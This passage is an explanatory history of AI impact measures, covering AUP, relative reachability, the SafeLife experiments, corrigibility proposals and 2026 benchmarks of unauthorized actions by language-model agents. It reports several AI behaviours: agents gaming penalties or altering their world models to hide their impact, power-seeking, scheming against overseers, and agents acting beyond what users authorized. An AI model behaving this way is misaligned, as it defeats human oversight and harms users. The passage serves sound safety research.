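Paul Christiano, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, questioned whether terrible outcomes involve more "objective impact" than the outcomes people intend. He argued that if people use AI to manage a complicated and fast-changing world, it will have a huge impact even when it works properly. He expected failure to look like the world gradually going wrong over months or years, which a limit on impact would not distinguish from success. He could imagine people needing low impact in one situation, where they could already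 build an AI capable of transforming the world, had all decided not to use it that way, and mainly feared doing so by accident. He thought this unlikely and warned against mistaking it for "the mainline".

Christiano's argument implies that an impact measure could work perfectly and still leave people exposed to the failures he considered more likely, though it doesn't rule out sudden catastrophes like the one in Krakovna's paperclip example.

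The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Yudkowsky worked, had been interested in a narrower use. In *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, Yudkowsky (2016) discussed advanced AI that carries out limited tasks for its users instead of making long-term plans of its own. He reported that MIRI and related organizations had become more interested in sponsoring technical work on such systems. MIRI's agenda for advanced machine learning, by Taylor and colleagues (2016), lists the open problem of writing objectives that discourage an "overly large impact" or many side effects. Armstrong gave MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute as his affiliations in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017), his paper with Levinstein.

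Yudkowsky was not confident that the problem had a solution. In a discussion below his Arbital article on low impact, he wrote that he would worry much less if there were a simple, trainable concept covering everything an AI shouldn't do. The concept would have to allow *pivotal acts*, his term for actions large enough to protect the world from other dangerous AI, and still work under strong optimization without failing in strange cases.

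AUP seemed to Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes on LessWrong, to aim at preventing only catastrophic side effects, not all harmful ones. Even if it succeeded, he argued, an AI with no other safeguard might still do a good deal of damage, so people could not safely use it to invent a better widget or help somebody's career. They would have to keep it for tasks that reduce the risk of human extinction, where lesser damage might be worth accepting. He complained that researchers often failed to say whether they aimed to prevent all harmful side effects or only catastrophic ones.

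Krakovna and Turner had different goals for impact measures. In the 2018 discussion of AUP, Krakovna wrote that "low impact" was the wrong target, because the point of building advanced AI is to have a large beneficial impact. She wanted to prevent unnecessary damage along the way. Turner had in mind an AI that would answer technical questions and help researchers solve alignment, so he was happy for it to be very limited.

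After a conversation with Krakovna, Armstrong illustrated the difference with the weather on Venus. If an AI cured cancer and Venus became one degree warmer, people would gladly accept that side effect. But if the AI was supposed to have a low impact, the warming would be an alarming sign, because only an immensely powerful system could have caused it. An AI of Turner's kind therefore needs less information about human values than one of Krakovna's, but it is much less useful. This fits Shah's argument that the three properties conflict.

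Evan Hubinger, a researcher associated with MIRI, was skeptical of both uses. Posting as evhub in 2019, he argued that adding a penalty to the training objective does little if training produces a model with some other goal. He also argued that a measure meant to improve the objective itself must cover nearly everything people care about, which makes it unclear what the measure adds.

Hubinger was more hopeful about using the mathematics of AUP to check whether a planning procedure is *value-neutral*, meaning it helps all goals equally. AUP averages the size of the changes across goals, and he proposed taking the standard deviation of the changes instead. If a procedure improves three goals by 3 points each, the average change is 3 but the standard deviation is zero, so the procedure is neutral. If it improves one goal by 3, worsens another by 3 and leaves the third alone, the average size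 of the change is 2, but the standard deviation is about 2.4. He thought such a check could help people verify that an AI doesn't favor simple, easily specified goals over the rest of what they want.

### The SafeLife experiments

Krakovna ended her list of concerns by saying the most informative next step was to try impact measures beyond simple gridworlds like hers, for example on Atari games. The largest such test used SafeLife, a set of environments based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbors they have. When Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) introduced SafeLife in *SafeLife 1.0*, they wrote that relative reachability and AUP needed further research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments.

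In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, which has billions of states, compared with dozens in earlier gridworlds. Their agent earned rewards for building patterns of gray cells or removing red ones, but nothing for leaving the existing green cells alone. They measured side effects by comparing the green cells at the end of an episode with how they would have looked without the agent.

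The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what it saw into a single number. That number became the only auxiliary goal, so nobody told the agent that green cells mattered. A second network spent a million steps learning how well the agent could pursue this arbitrary goal from different situations. For most of the remaining training, the agent received the game's reward minus the AUP penalty for this goal. The table compares the results with those of PPO, a standard learning algorithm, with no penalty.

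| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | higher than PPO | 27.8% of PPO's |
| Build patterns, more green cells | lower than PPO | 63% of PPO's |
| Build patterns, new cells appearing at random | 111% of PPO's | 39% of PPO's |
| Remove red cells | about the same | about 75% of PPO's |

These results are better than one might expect from Shah's argument, since the agent caused less damage and usually remained useful. Turner and colleagues also tried a naive penalty for every cell that differed from its starting value. On the three tasks where nothing changes unless the agent acts, the agent with this penalty prevented side effects about as well as AUP or better, though it usually earned less reward. Where new cells appeared at random, it wandered and usually earned no reward.

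These numbers should be treated with caution. The main tests used the same sets of eight environments that the agents had trained on. In a separate set of runs on the first task, AUP with its default settings caused just over half as many side effects as PPO, rather than 27.8%. Side effects tended to rise when agents met a new environment in every episode, although AUP still beat PPO. Using four or eight auxiliary goals made AUP perform worse, the opposite of what happened in earlier gridworlds, and Turner and colleagues could not explain why. The agent stopped moving when the penalty weight was high enough.

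SafeLife also does not address the bucket problem, because no two of its patterns looked alike but mattered differently to someone. The patterns worth protecting were easy to destroy and hard to rebuild, so a measure of lost options could protect them without knowing their value.

*Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators* (Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2021) tested whether agents without an impact penalty cause fewer side effects in SafeLife as they become more capable. Training one type of agent for 30 million steps instead of 5 million raised the share of tasks it passed from 4% to 30%, but also slightly increased its side effects. Among the more capable agents, damage was greatest in episodes with middling rewards, perhaps because the agent only partly knew what to do. More capable agents therefore still needed a way to avoid side effects, though there was limited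 evidence that AUP would provide one.

On AXRP, Krakovna called the SafeLife results encouraging but wanted to see an agent walk through a simulated room with walls and objects. She said nobody had yet done even basic tests in realistic settings. She also worried that a measure might do well in tests and give developers a false sense of security. They might then leave out other safeguards, and the agent could find a way to game the measure.

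### Three requirements for the real world

Fabian Schimpf and Lukas Fluri studied the methods in 2022 at AI Safety Camp, a program for people starting out in the field. In *Open problems in negative side effect minimization*, they set out three requirements for real-world use and argued that relative reachability, AUP and the future task approach did not meet them all. They ran no experiments.

They wanted a method to come with guarantees before an agent first acts in the real world. Under all three methods, the agent has to learn what it can reach or achieve. If it learns this in a simulation, the knowledge may not carry over to the real world. If it learns in the real world, it may cause harm before the penalty works. They gave AUP partial credit for some mathematical guarantees. They conceded that most machine learning lacks guarantees of this kind, but argued that people may not get a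 second attempt with a powerful AI.

Another requirement was that a method work when the agent can't observe everything and the world is chaotic. Predictions of what would happen without the agent become less reliable the longer the period they cover. This affects the future task approach most, because it has to simulate a world without the agent from the beginning, while the others can start from the latest step. AUP again did somewhat better, since an agent can learn to estimate its abilities without observing the whole world.

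Their last requirement was that a method must not prevent all high-impact actions, because some might be necessary. Their example was an AI that has to melt the world's graphics processors to stop somebody from building a dangerous rival. Krakovna's penalty allows a drastic action if the reward for it is large enough, but somebody has to foresee the need and write it into the reward. Many people would not want an AI to decide on such an action at all, so this requirement is easier to dispute than the other two.

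The future task approach also has a specific flaw in the rival AI case. Suppose a second AI would destroy the Earth if the agent did nothing. The imaginary reference agent then cannot complete any later task. The real agent gets extra reward only for later tasks that both agents can complete, so its extra reward is zero whatever it does. Even if it stops the second AI, only the original task reward guides it, and nothing discourages it from causing side effects of its own.

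## Why did Krakovna and others move on, and what is left of the idea?

In her May 2021 interview with AXRP, Krakovna still wanted to see more work on impact measures, including a better baseline, tests in realistic simulated rooms, and a better definition of interference. Her definition required that an agent with no task score best by following its default behavior, such as doing nothing. Filan pointed out that this determines only which behavior ranks first. An agent with a task has to do something else, so the ranking of the other behaviors matters too. In the Sushi world, the definition doesn't require that crossing the belt without touching the dish score better than crossing it and knocking the dish off. Krakovna agreed that this was a gap and said she had thought about it without getting very far.

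She was most excited about the conceptual side of the research, which she thought useful even if nobody built an impact measure into an advanced AI. She described an impact measure as a simple model of one part of human preferences, doing no harm. Working on it had revealed conflicts, such as between cleaning up after a task and undoing its results. A reward function learned from people would involve the same conflicts less obviously, so she thought researchers could use the test cases for learned reward functions too.

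### What Turner and Krakovna said about leaving

Turner was fairly optimistic about AUP in 2020. After finishing a series of posts on impact that had taken him about 700 hours, he published how confident he was in its main claims. He was 65% confident that some version of AUP would solve side effects in an extremely wide range of real-world tasks, for agents less capable than people. He was 70% confident in a conjecture that AI systems with the wrong goals tend to cause catastrophes because gaining power helps them pursue those goals. If the conjecture was true, he was 85% confident that an idealized AUP, in which an agent pursues its goal without becoming more able to pursue it, would prevent catastrophe. Together, the last two figures imply at least a roughly 60% chance that the idealized version would work. But he was only 25% confident that a simple formula for avoiding catastrophe exists.

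In *Looking back on my alignment PhD* (2022), Turner called AUP "pointless for AGI alignment", where AGI means AI with the full range of human abilities. He still thought it was cool that an agent in a complicated environment became cautious just by preserving its ability to pursue one random goal, but he wrote that he should have stopped working on impact measures much earlier. He said the same of his work on *power-seeking*, the tendency of agents to gain control over their environment because control helps with almost any goal.

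Turner's change of mind was smaller than it looks from the numbers. His 65% was about agents less capable than people, which the 2022 verdict doesn't cover. In 2020 he had also already said he was not that excited about using impact measures to restrain advanced AI. He expected competition to make developers cut corners, and he feared that the first one to set the penalty too low, or drop it, would cause a catastrophe. He valued the work for "deconfusion", which means making a subject clear enough to think about without talking nonsense. By 2022 he no longer thought that clearer concepts had justified so many years of work.

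Krakovna replied below Turner's post. She agreed that impact measures were "not super useful for alignment (apart from deconfusion)" and said she had moved on from the topic as well, but didn't say why. She asked why he regretted the work on power-seeking, which seemed useful to her. He asked whether she could imagine people later saying that alignment might not have been solved without it. She said she could, and thought researchers might use his mathematics to build systems that don't seek power, or that seek it only within safe limits. She had often referred colleagues at DeepMind to his paper.

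### What Krakovna did next

Krakovna published her last paper on side effects and her last post on baselines in 2020. In 2022 she co-wrote *Goal Misgeneralization*, which is about agents that learn the wrong goal even though their reward function is correct. That year she also contributed to *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans*, a collection of posts on how advanced AI might cause a catastrophe and how to prevent it. In 2023 she and Janos Kramar wrote *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*.

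After that, Krakovna turned to publishing on tests of the most capable AI models. A 2024 paper evaluates them for dangerous capabilities, and a 2025 paper evaluates them for stealth (the ability to get around human oversight) and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances). She has since worked on testing Google's Gemini models for scheming, in which an AI secretly works against the people overseeing it.

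### Why did they leave?

Turner's account suggests that he moved on because he found a more hopeful approach, rather than because of the unsolved objections. He became more pessimistic about AUP in the spring of 2022, after a researcher named Quintin Pope showed him a different approach to alignment, based on how people come to have their values. Turner noticed that this approach didn't supply any specific objection to AUP. He suspected that he had clung to the older ideas because he had no better reason for hope, and had felt free to doubt them once he found one. He also wrote that he had stayed with comfortable, well-defined problems because he enjoyed proving theorems. He was writing a list of his mistakes, so he may have been too hard on the work, but he had little reason to hide a technical objection if he had one.

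The objections probably mattered more to Krakovna, although she never said so. In 2021 she was dissatisfied with every existing baseline, and a year later she thought impact measures were not very useful. Her own measure, relative reachability, was also hard to scale up. Turner noted in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that the obvious way to compute it requires an estimate for every pair of states. A world with a million states has a trillion pairs. AUP, by contrast, needed only one auxiliary goal in SafeLife.

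Other problems may also have seemed more urgent. *Goal Misgeneralization* supports Hubinger's 2019 objection that an impact penalty does little if training gives the agent some other goal. So by 2022 Krakovna was studying one of the strongest reasons to doubt that an impact measure would be enough, but she has not said that this is why she changed topics.

Her work on power-seeking was less of a break. In a note that Filan added to the AXRP interview on her behalf, she warned that an agent with an incentive to interfere might take control of its environment so that people could not eliminate any options. The 2023 paper builds on Turner's mathematics to study a similar danger, but does not propose a penalty. It considers all the goals that would fit the feedback an agent received in training, and examines whether the agent is likely to seek power in new situations.

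Krakovna published her last side-effects paper in 2020 and had moved on by the middle of 2022, before ChatGPT came out, so the rise of language models doesn't explain the shift well. Even the 2023 work was not about them. When Turner criticized it, Krakovna replied that it assumed standard reinforcement learning and was not intended to apply to language models.

Language models may better explain why she and others didn't come back. An impact penalty works by changing an agent's score, so it is meant for agents that look for whatever behavior scores best. In a later comment on a 2022 survey of her team's opinions, Krakovna wrote that the best language models seemed "surprisingly non-consequentialist for their level of capability", meaning that they were less prone than she might have expected to choose actions purely for their results. If so, the paperclip scenario that motivated impact measures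 was a worse fit for the systems people were building. This is an inference from her remark, and her later work on scheming shows that she did not think language models were safe.

### Impact penalties since 2021

Some researchers kept proposing impact penalties. In 2022 Charlie Griffin and colleagues published one that penalizes an agent at each step for the change in its distance from the baseline since the previous step. The total penalty depends only on how far the final state is from the baseline, so an agent can make a temporary mess if it cleans up before it finishes.

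*Low-impact agency* (2023), a review of the field, describes this method alongside relative reachability, AUP and the future task approach. It also discusses a problem that earlier work had mostly not addressed. An agent can judge its impact only with its own model of the world. As the agent learns more, the model may change so much that what counts as low impact in it no longer matches what people mean by the term. The agent could also alter the model to make its own actions appear harmless. The review argues that the agent would have a stronger incentive to do this than to tamper with a reward signal, because a false estimate of impact would free it to pursue its real goals.

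The review does not give up on low impact. It proposes that AI systems learn what counts as impact from people, and gives several reasons why this should be easier than learning all their values:

- The estimate has to be accurate only for actions with a low impact. For anything worse, it just has to be high enough to steer the agent away.
- Overestimating impact is fairly safe, since it only makes the agent more cautious than necessary.
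- The measure can use rough signs of harm. Few people care about the Moon for its own sake, but if it disappeared, something they do care about would probably change.
- People agree about impact more than about value. Gandhi and Hitler would have disagreed about whether invading Poland was good, but not about whether it was a big change.

The last point works well for invasions but less well for Armstrong's bucket of bath water, which matters to only one person. The review suggests treating an action as high-impact if anyone would consider it high-impact. That would protect the bath water, but if the agent had to satisfy enough people, it might again be allowed to do almost nothing.

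The review suggests a practical method, which is to train a model to understand the world and then train a separate classifier on human ratings of impact. Using it means giving up hope of a value-agnostic measure, as Krakovna had by 2021. The resulting impact measure also looks much like any other safety filter that learns from human judgments.

More recent papers use the older formulas directly. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) has an agent imagine how an action would affect a range of possible situations, and penalizes the action if the result is worse than doing nothing at that step. This comparison is the stepwise inaction baseline, which Krakovna had turned against five years earlier. The paper credits Krakovna and Turner for the baseline and notes that it avoids penalizing the same action several times.

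AUP is also part of a proposal for *corrigible* agents, which let people correct them and shut them down. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the agent five separate objectives, in strict order of priority: defer to people, preserve their access to the off switch, tell the truth, have a low impact, and do its task. The low-impact objective extends AUP to agents that act on beliefs about the world instead of observing it completely.

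A large enough reward can outweigh Krakovna's penalty, but under the strict order, where low impact always comes before the task, no reward seems able to justify even a small impact. That may be a reasonable tradeoff for an agent that reliably accepts shutdown, but Krakovna and her colleagues had chosen a penalty to avoid a ban like this.

Krakovna had suggested finding the penalty weight by trial and error. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) instead adjusts the weight while the system is running, with a formal guarantee about how often violations occur. It also replaces AUP's estimates of how well the agent could pursue other goals with any scoring function the designer chooses. Adjusting the weight this way is an improvement on guessing it, but a limit on the rate of violations is more useful against small, repeated harms than against a catastrophe that only has to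 happen once. The designer also still needs a score that reflects what people care about.

### Side effects of language-model agents

Researchers now test for side effects in agents that use language models to handle email or write software. These tests have the same aim as Krakovna's work but don't use an impact penalty. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 leading models 201 tasks involving email, calendars and tickets. An automatic check of the actions in each run determined whether the agent had met the user's goal and whether it had done anything the user had not authorized, such as changing the wrong item or contacting the wrong person. The models took unauthorized actions in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of the runs where they met the goal.

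The agents in *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) did much worse. They completed about 95% of a set of harmless coding tasks, but did so without causing unintended harm only 37% of the time. This shows that an agent can be very good at its task and still bad at avoiding side effects, but it doesn't estimate how often coding agents cause damage in ordinary use, because the researchers selected the tasks to study such harm. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), another test of whether agents go beyond harmless requests, cites Krakovna's 2020 work on specification gaming, in which an AI satisfies the wording of its objective without doing what the designer intended.

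These tests are designed like the 2017 gridworlds, where a hidden performance function checked for damage that the reward left out. But the newer tests define a side effect differently. *Task Success Is Not Enough* looks at whether the user authorized an action, not how much the action changed the world. A measure such as relative reachability would have trouble with this distinction. Nobody can reliably unsend an email, so the measure would penalize a message to the right person about as heavily as the same message to the wrong one.

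The models took unauthorized actions most often when requests were ambiguous, in 38.8% of runs, compared with an average of 8.4% on the other tasks. An impact penalty might make an agent more hesitant in such cases, but the agent still would not know which of two people called Alex the user meant.
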